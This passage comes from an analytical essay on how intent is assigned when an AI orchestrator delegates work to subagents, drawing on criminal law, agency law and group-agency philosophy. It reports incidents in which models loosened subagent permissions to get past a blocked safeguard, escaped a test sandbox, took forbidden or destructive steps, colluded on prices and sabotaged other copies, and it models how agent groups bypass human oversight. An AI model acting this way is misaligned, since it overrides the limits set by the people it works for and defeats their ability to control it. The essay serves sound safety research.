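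The word "irresponsible" in the Code covers people such as small children, whose choices do not count as a responsible adult's would. If being software were enough to make a subagent irresponsible, so that its actions belonged to the orchestrator, the orchestrator's choices would likewise belong to the team that asked for a passing build and had no thought of stopping the backups, because the orchestrator is software too. In SearchSwarm, the same model even fills both roles. The case for placing intent with the orchestrator therefore has to rest on what the orchestrator knew and planned and the subagent did not.

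If the subagent knows what the service does, it is not innocent, and the nearest legal comparison is complicity. Kadish explains that someone who intentionally helps or encourages another person to commit a crime can share the guilt for it. Similarly, in the named step, the orchestrator asks for the stop, the subagent knowingly carries it out, and both intend it. The view is then right about the orchestrator but wrong if it treats the subagent as a mere instrument.

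### "However you can"

Suppose the brief reads only "free the space however you can". The orchestrator clearly intends the subagent to use some method, but it is less clear that the orchestrator intends the method the subagent chooses.

One argument for this view starts from Bratman's observation that plans are usually partial. People settle on an end and fill in the details later, or let someone else fill them in. On this account, the orchestrator left part of its plan open and adopted in advance whatever the subagent would choose. The Model Penal Code offers some support, since it generally treats a conditional purpose as a purpose. An orchestrator that reasons "stop the service if nothing else works" has a conditional purpose, and in the backup case the condition was met.

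The opposing argument is that intending some method is different from intending a particular one. Someone who phones for a taxi intends a taxi to come, but doesn't intend it to be any particular one of the firm's 40 cars. If one breaks down and the firm sends another, the caller's plan has not gone wrong. Similarly, compressing some logs might have suited the orchestrator's purpose just as well, and the orchestrator would have done nothing to bring about the stop in particular. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 22* takes a similarly narrow approach to accomplices, under which encouragement makes someone an accomplice only if they purposely encourage "specific conduct".

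The California Court of Appeal considered a real open instruction in *People v. Luparello* (1986). Luparello was searching for a woman and hoped to get information from a friend of her husband's. He gathered some men, one of whom said they were going to "thump" the person who had the information. One carried a sword, and another had nunchakus and loaded a rifle. Luparello said he would like the information at any cost. The men failed to get the information, and one of them later waited outside the friend's home and shot him dead.

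The court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder. According to Kadish, it reasoned that people who encourage one crime are also responsible for further crimes that foreseeably follow from it, whether or not they planned them. It did not rely on reading "at any cost" to include killing. In *People v. Chiu* (2014), the Supreme Court of California likewise distinguished liability for the intended crime from liability for its natural and probable consequences. Kadish objects that the rule made Luparello guilty of a premeditated killing that he had neither premeditated nor in any sense intended. Blomberg's Stringer, by contrast, intended a death and escaped liability. Luparello's case is therefore good evidence that an open instruction can make its author responsible for the method chosen, but it does little to show that the author intended that method.

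The table applies both answers to the four variants.

| Variant | If intending some method includes the method chosen | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Named step | The orchestrator intended the stop, since the brief named it | The same |
| Foreseen step | It intended the stop | It expected the stop, and intended it only if it delegated in order to get it |
| Knowing subagent | It intended the stop, with no idea what the service does | It did not intend the stop, though it may have been careless |
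| Shared ignorance | The same as with a knowing subagent | The same as with a knowing subagent |

Neither column seems right in every case. The first implies that an orchestrator can intend to stop a service it has never heard of. The second makes it too easy for an orchestrator to avoid intending a step, since it could expect the step, welcome it, and leave it out of the brief.

It seems better to ask whether the orchestrator considered the method and accepted it as a way to reach its goal. If it did, it had at least a conditional purpose that the subagent stop the service. Foreseen results that do not serve the goal remain unintended. Bratman's strategic bomber accepts the children's deaths, but they do nothing for his plan, whereas stopping the service frees the space. If the orchestrator never considered the stop, it intended only that the space be free. Under this test, it intended the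 stop in the cases where it named or foresaw that step, but not where only the subagent knew of it or where neither did.

An orchestrator that did not intend the stop may still have been at fault. In Kadish's example, a bedridden employee wants some records from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. When the burglar later robs the safe, the employee is at fault for risking a burglary, not for taking part in one. Under the Code, he would be reckless if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of it but was not. An orchestrator that writes "however you can" about a server it knows nothing about might be either.

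### If the orchestrator did not know

The orchestrator's obvious defence is that it did not know what the subagent would do. If the subagent acted knowingly, this is true, and it is a good defence on the question of intent. But people sometimes deliberately avoid knowing things, which courts address through the doctrine of wilful blindness.

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, agreed to supply deep fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Because Pentalpha bought the fryer in Hong Kong, it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported that he had found no infringement.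 SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe the patent. The case is a closer match for delegation than most because it concerned a company that got others to do the prohibited act.

The justices held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but that wilful blindness satisfies this requirement. A wilfully blind defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person, by contrast, only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the justices rejected that test because it required no active effort to stay ignorant. They still ruled against Pentalpha. Its president held American patents himself and knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent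 markings. The justices could think of no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later.

Evidence for the first requirement might be reasoning in the transcript where the orchestrator concludes that a backup service is probably locking the old files. It would be weaker evidence if the orchestrator had only read the service's name in a list of running services, because a model can read something and not use it.

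For the second requirement, we would need something the orchestrator did. The closest parallel to Pentalpha's lawyer is an orchestrator that asks another subagent to check whether the clean-up is safe, but leaves out the locked files it has just been reasoning about. The orchestrator might also start to look up what the process does and stop when the answer begins to appear. Or a subagent might report that it needs to know what the process is before continuing, and the orchestrator might give the job to a new subagent without answering. An instruction to report only the amount of space freed would be suspicious if the orchestrator normally asks its subagents to describe their methods.

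Much of what keeps an orchestrator ignorant would not count as a deliberate step to avoid knowing. Claude Code keeps a subagent's commands out of its report, but the product's designers arranged that. One of the lawyers in Farrar's article describes an agent spreading a task over thousands of subagents. Leaving most of that work unread is not a deliberate step either, and is closer to the indifference that the justices found insufficient. Habits that an orchestrator picks up because its training rewarded results it did not see produced would not count either. An orchestrator may also leave something out of a brief simply to save space, so there is stronger evidence that the omission was deliberate if the brief included less important details about the same server.

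Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, since their blame may depend on why they stayed ignorant. An orchestrator might have a good reason, such as keeping confidential material away from agents that do not need it.

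Kennedy's more useful point here is that the facts supporting a finding of wilful blindness are often evidence of actual knowledge, which juries usually have to infer from conduct anyway. If an orchestrator correctly identifies the backup service as the likely obstacle in its reasoning, we may not need the doctrine of wilful blindness to conclude that it knew enough.

Even when wilful blindness applies, it establishes only knowledge. It can show that a case that looked like the variant with a knowing subagent was really one where the orchestrator foresaw the step. We would still have to ask whether the orchestrator accepted the stop as a way to free the space.

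### Where the view fails

The view is weakest when the subagent departs from its instructions. Suppose the orchestrator tells the subagent to delete only temporary files and leave all services running, but the subagent stops the backup service. Kadish discusses a similar case with Williams, in which a father gives his son the car keys to fetch petrol, aware that the boy may take the car for a joyride. The boy does, and drives recklessly. Williams thinks the father was reckless in looking after his keys, which is not the same as driving recklessly. Kadish replies that the father could share the guilt for a crime of recklessness if the known risk was great enough, but neither suggests that the father intended the joyride.

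An orchestrator that delegates to a subagent with a record of ignoring limits is in the father's position. It may have been reckless, but stopping the service was part of the subagent's plan and contrary to the orchestrator's, whatever the developer's rules require of subagents. This does not apply if the limit was only for show. Suppose the orchestrator had learned from earlier reports that its subagents were stopping services despite the instruction, and it kept accepting the results and sending out the same brief. The written limit would then be poor evidence of what the orchestrator planned.

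The view also fails if the brief didn't mention services but the orchestrator would have refused if the subagent had asked to stop one. By Bratman's second mark, that refusal suggests that the subagent's plan conflicted with the orchestrator's own. "However you can" then had an unstated limit, as the order to buy shoes did.

We can partly test for this by rerunning the task until the subagent finds the locked files, then asking the orchestrator whether to stop the backup service. A yes would be fairly good evidence that its instruction covered stopping the service. A refusal is harder to interpret because the question itself draws attention to the backups, as the added sentence about explosives may have done with GPT-4. An orchestrator might refuse when asked about a step that it was willing to leave unmentioned.

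We would also expect a refusal from an orchestrator that had avoided being asked. Pentalpha's lawyer might well have given a different opinion if he had known about the copying, which is presumably why nobody told him. So we need to know what the orchestrator would have answered and whether it did anything to prevent the question. If it would sincerely have refused and did nothing to avoid being asked, it did not use the subagent to stop the service, even if it wrote the brief carelessly.

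## The view that the subagent owns the step it chose

On this view, the intent to stop the backup service lies with the subagent, because the subagent made that step part of its plan when it could have reported that the space was not available. An orchestrator that would sincerely have refused to stop the service had no such step in its own plan.

Much of the case rests on which agent had the relevant facts. An orchestrator with no information about any lock could not have weighed stopping the service against compressing some logs. Only the subagent could have had a plan about the service, and only the subagent would have stopped it again after a restart. A cautious subagent given the same brief would have left the service running, so the brief alone did not determine the decision to stop it.

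That last argument also works in reverse, because the service might equally have kept running if the same subagent had received a brief that mentioned the backups. Both agents affected the outcome, but only the subagent decided what to do about this service, since the orchestrator had never heard of it.

The subagent also had other options. In Claude Code it usually can't question the user, but it can stop and report the obstacle. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers, agents can message each other, so a subagent can ask the orchestrator before it acts. A subagent can also refuse, and experiments have measured how often executing agents do. A subagent that could have asked but went ahead anyway is hard to describe as a mere instrument.

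### One step in two plans

Whether a step is a means or a side effect depends on the plan, so the same step can be one agent's means and another's side effect. Suppose the orchestrator knows that the build needs only 50 GB but asks for 200 GB because it is a generous round number. The subagent finds 60 GB of unlocked temporary files and has to stop the backup service to get the rest. Stopping the service is the subagent's means, since it would otherwise miss its subgoal. For the orchestrator, it is a side effect of delegating, because the build would have passed with the first 60 GB.

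In the original backup case, the build needed the full 200 GB, so stopping the service helped the orchestrator reach its goal and was not strictly a side effect. But if the orchestrator didn't know about the service, stopping it was not the orchestrator's means either, because the orchestrator hadn't planned on it. The view therefore shouldn't claim that whatever a subagent chooses is a side effect for the orchestrator. It needs only the weaker claim that a step can be part of one agent's plan but not the other's.

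The subagent can share ownership of a step with the orchestrator, since both agents intend the stop when the brief names it. The view is mistaken if it treats the last agent to decide as the only one that intended anything.

### Assignments and frolics

Courts have long had to separate what workers do for an employer from what they do for themselves. In the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a street where, according to the master, the cart had no reason to be. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had gone out of his way while on the master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve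 any purpose of the employer.

By this test, the subagent in the backup case was not on a frolic, because its assignment was to free the space and it stopped the service to do that. It would have been on a frolic if it had stopped the service to get computing power for a project of its own.

A step can still be part of the delegated work even if it was explicitly prohibited. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's omnibus and overturned it, although his employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other omnibuses. The company was still liable because he had been doing its business, even though he did it in a way it had forbidden. A subagent that stops a service after being told to leave all services running is in much the same position as the driver.

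The company's liability does not show that it intended the collision, just as Luparello's conviction did not show that he intended the killing. The doctrine therefore can't show that an orchestrator intended the stop. The orchestrator is also more like a foreman than an employer, since a foreman assigns work but is not usually liable for a worker's mistakes.

We can use the distinction to infer what kind of plan the subagent had. A step within the assignment suggests that the subagent chose a bad means to a goal it was given, and a clearer brief or stricter limits may prevent another such step. A frolic suggests that the subagent had a goal nobody gave it, and rewriting the brief would do little to change that.

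### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It distinguishes between Anthropic, which has the most authority over Claude, operators, who build products on Anthropic's platform, and users. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so a subagent should ordinarily follow its brief. The subagent's output counts as information for the orchestrator, not as an instruction. Anthropic trains its models on the constitution but accepts that their outputs might not always conform to it.

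The orchestrator's authority is limited by a rule that ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' policies, quotes in its record *Multi-Agent Trust and Prompt Injection Risk*. ConductAtlas attributes the rule to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document in which the developer reports how it tested the model. Under this rule, a Claude model working for an orchestrator should behave "safely and ethically regardless of the instruction source", because it cannot verify that the orchestrator is Claude or that the orchestrator hasn't been compromised. A subagent therefore can't excuse a harmful step by pointing to its brief, or assume that the orchestrator has checked that the step is safe.

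OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, but noted a new statement that the model should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That rule applies to the orchestrator, which may not send a subagent to stop services if it may not stop them itself.

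The earlier version, from OpenAI (2025), gives messages from other models and from tools no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. This rule is meant to prevent agents from taking a peer's message as authorisation, as some did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A brief's authority seems to depend on how the application delivers it, since the application assigns each message its role. The same brief has a user's authority if it arrives as a user's message but none by default if it arrives in a tool's output.

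The 2025 version also sets duties for both the model that delegates and the agent that does the work. A model needs explicit authorisation to start subagents, and it must ensure that they, and any subagents they start, keep to the scope it agreed with the user. The agent that does the work must pursue a goal only in ways that its instructions state or logically require. It should prefer reversible steps, and OpenAI suggests backing up the current state before an irreversible one. The subagent in the backup case instead switched off the backups and then deleted files.

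According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version lets users explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which they could not do before. An orchestrator whose brief has a user's authority could presumably do the same. But "Free the space however you can" seems too vague to count as an explicit override, since it doesn't mention side effects.

None of these rules settles who intended the stop, because an agent can fail in a duty without intending the harm that follows. But they weaken the objection that a subagent has no real choice because it exists to carry out its brief, since both developers want a model that will sometimes decline.

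### What the system cards report

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of users in April 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports rare instances of it starting subagents with permissions "less restrictive than what the user likely intends". Automated monitoring of internal use found this in less than 0.01 per cent of model outputs, the figure most directly relevant to delegation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, calls the behaviour "subagent permission escalation".

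Anthropic ascribes the behaviour to the model that starts the subagent, though that label is easy to misread as meaning that subagents raised their own permissions. The behaviour is therefore evidence about orchestrators and doesn't support the view that subagents own their steps. In the one instance that Anthropic describes, an earlier version of the model tried to start an agent that would skip permission checks, and a safeguard blocked it. The model then started an agent with ordinary permissions. The new agent's software did stop to ask for permission, but the orchestrator had already arranged for its requests to be approved automatically.

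The rate is also a share of all completions. Most completions presumably start no subagent, so the share of delegations with loosened permissions could be considerably higher than 0.01 per cent. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports very rare cases of the model launching subagents with permission checks disabled.

Episodes where a model chose a forbidden method for its task are better evidence for the view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version that opened a website in a way its instructions clearly ruled out. In its written reasoning, the model called the rule unambiguous, then argued that this reading would make the restriction absurd, and went ahead without telling the user. If a subagent left similar reasoning in its transcript, that would be strong evidence that it chose the step against its instructions, whatever the orchestrator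 intended.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such steps to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. In employment law terms, the steps were not frolics. The closest case to a frolic involved an earlier version of Mythos Preview. A simulated user told it to escape from a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites, unasked, to demonstrate its success. Anthropic still regards the model's severe incidents as attempts, at least loosely, to solve the task by unwanted means.

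Anthropic calls many of these actions "reckless", a word it uses loosely for cases where a model appears to ignore safety constraints that are explicit or common sense. Anthropic generally does not mean to imply anything about how the model assessed the risk, so we can't infer from the word that the model foresaw the harm or was reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense of consciously disregarding a risk.

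When researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, they regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment, even where its written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Anthropic reports similar evidence that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. But a subagent can know that a step breaks a rule without knowing what the step will cause. For example, it could recognise that it was not supposed to touch running services and not know that this one made the backups.

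A subagent may also sometimes take a destructive step without carefully comparing its options. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when researchers strengthened internal patterns in Mythos Preview associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and acted destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The view can still hold, since people intend many things they do without deliberating, but it should rest on the choice and not on any deliberation behind it.

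Rates of destructive action depend heavily on the model and the test. The same summary gives Mythos Preview a failure rate of 0.8 per cent on one test of destructive actions, compared with 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models continued from prefilled coding transcripts, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48 per cent. Two subagents with the same brief could therefore differ considerably in how likely they are to stop a service, which is a reason to look at the subagent.

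Little of this evidence directly concerns subagents, though. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the Opus 5 assessment. Its review criticised the draft for not discussing how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents, and added that preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse settings with several agents. Until it does, applying these findings to subagents means assuming that a model behaves similarly when another model instructs it.

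### A harm the subagent could not recognise

One objection is that a subagent cannot own a harm it lacked the information to recognise. If it saw only an unfamiliar process locking some files, it seems unfair to hold it responsible for a week of lost data.

The objection is right about the lost data, but it doesn't show that the subagent did not intend the stop. Suppose a visitor to a hospital flips an unmarked switch in a corridor and cuts the power to a refrigerator full of vaccines. The visitor intended to flip the switch but did not know about the vaccines. Not knowing about them doesn't settle whether the visitor should have asked someone first.

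The subagent can be asked the same questions in each version of the backup case, including the one where the orchestrator's brief falsely describes the service as "a leftover process".

| Variant | Did the subagent intend to stop the process? | Did it know that backups would end? | What did it have reason to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named step | Yes | Yes | Whether the data had another copy |
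| Foreseen step or knowing subagent | Yes | Yes | Whether the data had another copy, and whether the team would accept the stop |
| Shared ignorance | Yes | No | What the process was for |
| False description in the brief | Yes | No | Little, unless something on the server contradicted the brief |

The view is correct about every entry in the first column, but extending it to claim that the subagent owns whatever followed goes too far. The lost data is still a side effect, even when the subagent knew that backups would end.

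How much checking is reasonable depends on what it costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that looking up an unfamiliar process takes a minute, that stopping one without looking has a 1 in 200 chance of destroying a week of someone's work, and that a working week is 2,400 minutes. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so the subagent should look. These numbers are invented, but the check is usually so cheap that the probability would have to be very small before skipping it made sense.

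The subagent's ignorance is a much better defence if checking would not have helped. For example, the process might have had a meaningless name and no documentation, and the orchestrator might have been unable to answer a question about it. With the false description, the subagent had an answer from an agent whose instructions it would ordinarily follow. The rule about behaving ethically whatever the source would still require it to react to signs that the answer was wrong, such as a recent backup file with the process's name on it, but can hardly require it to investigate every statement in every brief.

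A subagent can also be wilfully blind, as in *Global-Tech*, if it suspects that the process is important and deliberately avoids finding out. If it never considered whether the process was important, it was at most careless.

An incident reported by Anthropic shows why these questions need separate answers. A researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to end a particular evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model used a method that shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. It intended to end the one evaluation and chose the method. Shutting down the others was a side effect because it did not help fulfill the request, and it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the model foresaw it. But after those warnings, the model had reason to check what else its method would shut down.

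## The view that the intention belongs to the system as a whole

Sometimes no single agent holds the whole plan. Suppose the software team's agents share a ticket queue, and a simple program opens a ticket to remove each obstacle that an agent reports. The orchestrator asks for 200 GB of free space. One subagent tries to delete the old files and reports that a process called stor7 has them locked. The program opens a ticket, "stop stor7", and a second subagent stops it without learning what the ticket is for. The first subagent then finds the files unlocked and deletes them. A third subagent's earlier inventory of the server lists stor7 as the backup service, but nobody consults it.

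The first subagent knew about the lock but stopped nothing. The second meant to stop stor7, but only to complete its ticket. The orchestrator learned of neither the lock nor the stop. Still, the stop was no accident. If stor7 restarts and locks the files again, the program will open another ticket, and it will keep doing so until the space is free. Bratman counts this kind of persistence among the marks of intention, and here the system shows it more clearly than any agent in it. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test also supports attributing the intention to the system, since the system would not have stopped stor7 if the files had been unlocked from the start.

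This is close to the strongest case for saying that the system intended the stop. Whether we find intent can depend on where we draw the agent boundary, but here any boundary around a single agent leaves out part of the plan.

### Groups as agents

The best-known account of how groups such as companies, governments, churches and universities can have intentions comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011). As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they count anything as an agent if it has states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. These conditions concern what the states do, regardless of what they are made of. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List later drew a parallel between organisations and AI systems, since both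 are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society.

The ticket system arguably meets the conditions. Its 200 GB target serves as its motivation, its tickets represent the obstacles, and the program connects the two. A sceptic could reply that the group's attitudes are only the sum of its members' attitudes, so calling the group an agent adds nothing.

Pettit answers this in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* with what he calls the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three subagents must decide whether to stop a process, and all agree that the system should do so only if nothing important uses the process and stopping it would free enough space.

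| | Nothing important uses it | Stopping it frees enough space | Stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent B | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, it stops the process, although two of its three subagents think it should not. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it leaves the process running while accepting both reasons for stopping it. Pettit argues that any group with purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by being rational as a group, even when that means overruling its members' conclusions. He holds that a group that does this is an intentional subject.

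The dilemma shows that we can't infer a group's decision from its members' conclusions. It shows less clearly that the group must have an intention that no member has, because someone or something has to apply the voting rule. If the orchestrator collects the votes on the premises, accepts both and orders the stop, then the orchestrator has the beliefs and the plan, and we don't need a group agent. Every member lacks the plan only if a fixed program counts the votes.

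Members can also vote strategically. Subagent C, which thinks that something important uses the process, can keep the process running by falsely reporting that stopping it would free too little space. That report changes the majority vote on the second premise to "no". Someone who treated the group as one agent would conclude that it had misjudged the space, and would look for whatever had misled it. They would miss the real explanation, that C wanted the process left alone, because finding it requires examining the agents separately.

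### Adding up what the parts know

In the ticket system, one subagent had information that stor7 was the backup service, another had information that it held the locks, and a third stopped it. If we combine the subagents' information and actions, the system knowingly disabled the backups. American law has a version of this reasoning, called the collective knowledge doctrine.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning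 that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work. Without such a rule, a company could avoid knowing almost anything by splitting the work among enough employees.

But the judge combined only what the employees knew. The offence also required wilfulness, so the jury had to find either that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. Other courts have been wary of going even that far. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), an appeals court refused to let jurors combine what different employees knew as proof that a company had knowingly made false claims for government money.

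The objection that added-up knowledge is not an intention seems right even apart from these cases, because the parts may never combine the facts they hold. If stor7 had been a games server, every agent in the ticket system would have done the same thing. The inventory entry affected no agent's actions, so the system did not aim to end the backups, and it is hard to say that it even foresaw that result. The entry does support a charge of carelessness, since the system could easily have checked.

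An experiment by Anthropic shows how often agents fail to combine what they know, even when they talk to each other. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these favoured the better option when combined. Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85 per cent of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups running on the other models. Random voting would produce a majority for the better option about 31 per cent of the time, not counting ties. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

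Members of most of these groups had the decisive facts between them, but the groups did not act on them. By List and Pettit's conditions, it would be a mistake to say that such a group believed what its members separately knew, because the group could not process that information. Mythos 5 groups usually could, so it is more reasonable to treat their members' combined knowledge as the group's, at least when the members have a chance to talk.

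### Copies of one model

An orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of one model, which is a reason to treat them as a single agent. Lan and colleagues took roughly this position about SearchSwarm. Copies do share tendencies to respond to a situation in a certain way, but agents can share these tendencies without sharing a plan.

The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference in 1990 with people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance company could make the same movements in an outdoor ballet. The strangers each have their own plan to stay dry, whereas the dancers are carrying out a shared plan. If one dancer missed a cue, the others would probably adjust to save the performance.

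Anthropic found that copies of its models sometimes acted alike because they shared a disposition and sometimes because they shared a plan. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and could not otherwise coordinate, their shared disposition led them all to flood it with requests, which suited none of them. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel formed a shared plan, explicitly agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. That could be a tacit agreement or just the same policy responding to the same numbers, and the prices alone aren't enough to determine which.

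Copies can also have plans that conflict. Anthropic had three copies of a model convert the same program to three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Their instructions set them against each other despite any unity they had from their shared training.

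Whether agents are copies of one model matters for the remedy, because retraining that model changes them all. Shared dispositions can also do as much damage as a shared plan. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues from cases including the July 2026 swarm that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave in some context, others are likely to follow. But if ten copies each stop a service on a different server because they found it in the way, there are ten intentions of the same kind, and no reason to attribute an eleventh to the group.

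### Groups that behave differently from their members

The view would gain support if groups did things that their members would not do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents and teams had to write a business proposal, such as how to make a regional bank more profitable. These tasks were based on cases where American regulators had punished companies for how they pursued similar goals. In the other two tasks, they had to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

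An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for what the study calls ethics, meaning how well they followed the principles in Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, where single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale of 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

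The gap varied greatly between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared for the business proposals and the sepsis program but stayed the same for the news program. The two OpenAI models in the study showed little or no gap on most tasks. So teams don't always behave worse than their members, but a model that behaves well on its own won't necessarily behave well in a team of its copies.

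The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a task tended to drop out. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out unverified sources, while the teams' programs almost never had explicit safeguards. We can explain this loss by what each agent received in the handover.

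The second reason fits the group view better. When some agents objected to a proposal or refused to work on it, others ignored their emails, stopped writing to them and finished the work without them. The team carried on despite losing members, much as a single agent with an intention works around an obstacle. But each agent may simply have stopped writing to a colleague who wasn't helping with its own task. Anderson points out that such a group could be described either as members who each became worse through contact with the others, or as an agent in its own right that is less aligned than its members. To tell which description is right, one could take an agent out of a team, keep its context, and give it the whole problem to solve alone. If it then behaved well, the fault would lie in how the team divided and combined the work.

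Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show mathematically that a group can lack a safety property that all of its members have. The property is corrigibility, the willingness to let humans intervene or switch an agent off. In their model, an agent can act, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if

*u*(wait) ≥ max{*u*(act), *u*(off)}

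where *u* is the value the agent expects. Waiting helps because the human knows the true value of the action and will usually block a harmful one. But the human sometimes errs, and the parameter β measures how often. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, which means that it is uncertain enough to want the human's help.

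In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ and β both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each cell of the table lists agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

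| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The table leaves out switching off, which is never the best choice for either agent. Agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or waits. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting, so both launch and bypass the manager. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money, and launches to avoid the risk that the manager will approve only that campaign.

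The result depends on how the two actions combine. If their joint value is the sum of their separate values, corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, but a small departure from that sum can be enough to make the group incorrigible. For example, if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects its launch to add 0.55, which is over the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate, so an orchestrator that could tell both to wait might avoid the problem.

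The table suggests that this is evidence against the view, although it looks like good evidence for it. Both agents expect more when both wait (0.39 and 0.40) than when both launch (−0.10 and 0.10). A single agent with either one's beliefs would have scrapped the campaign it distrusted and asked the manager about the other. The group bypasses the manager because it is not acting as one agent. Each member intends to launch for its own reasons, and their separate plans together result in the loss of human control over both campaigns.

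### How much unity is enough

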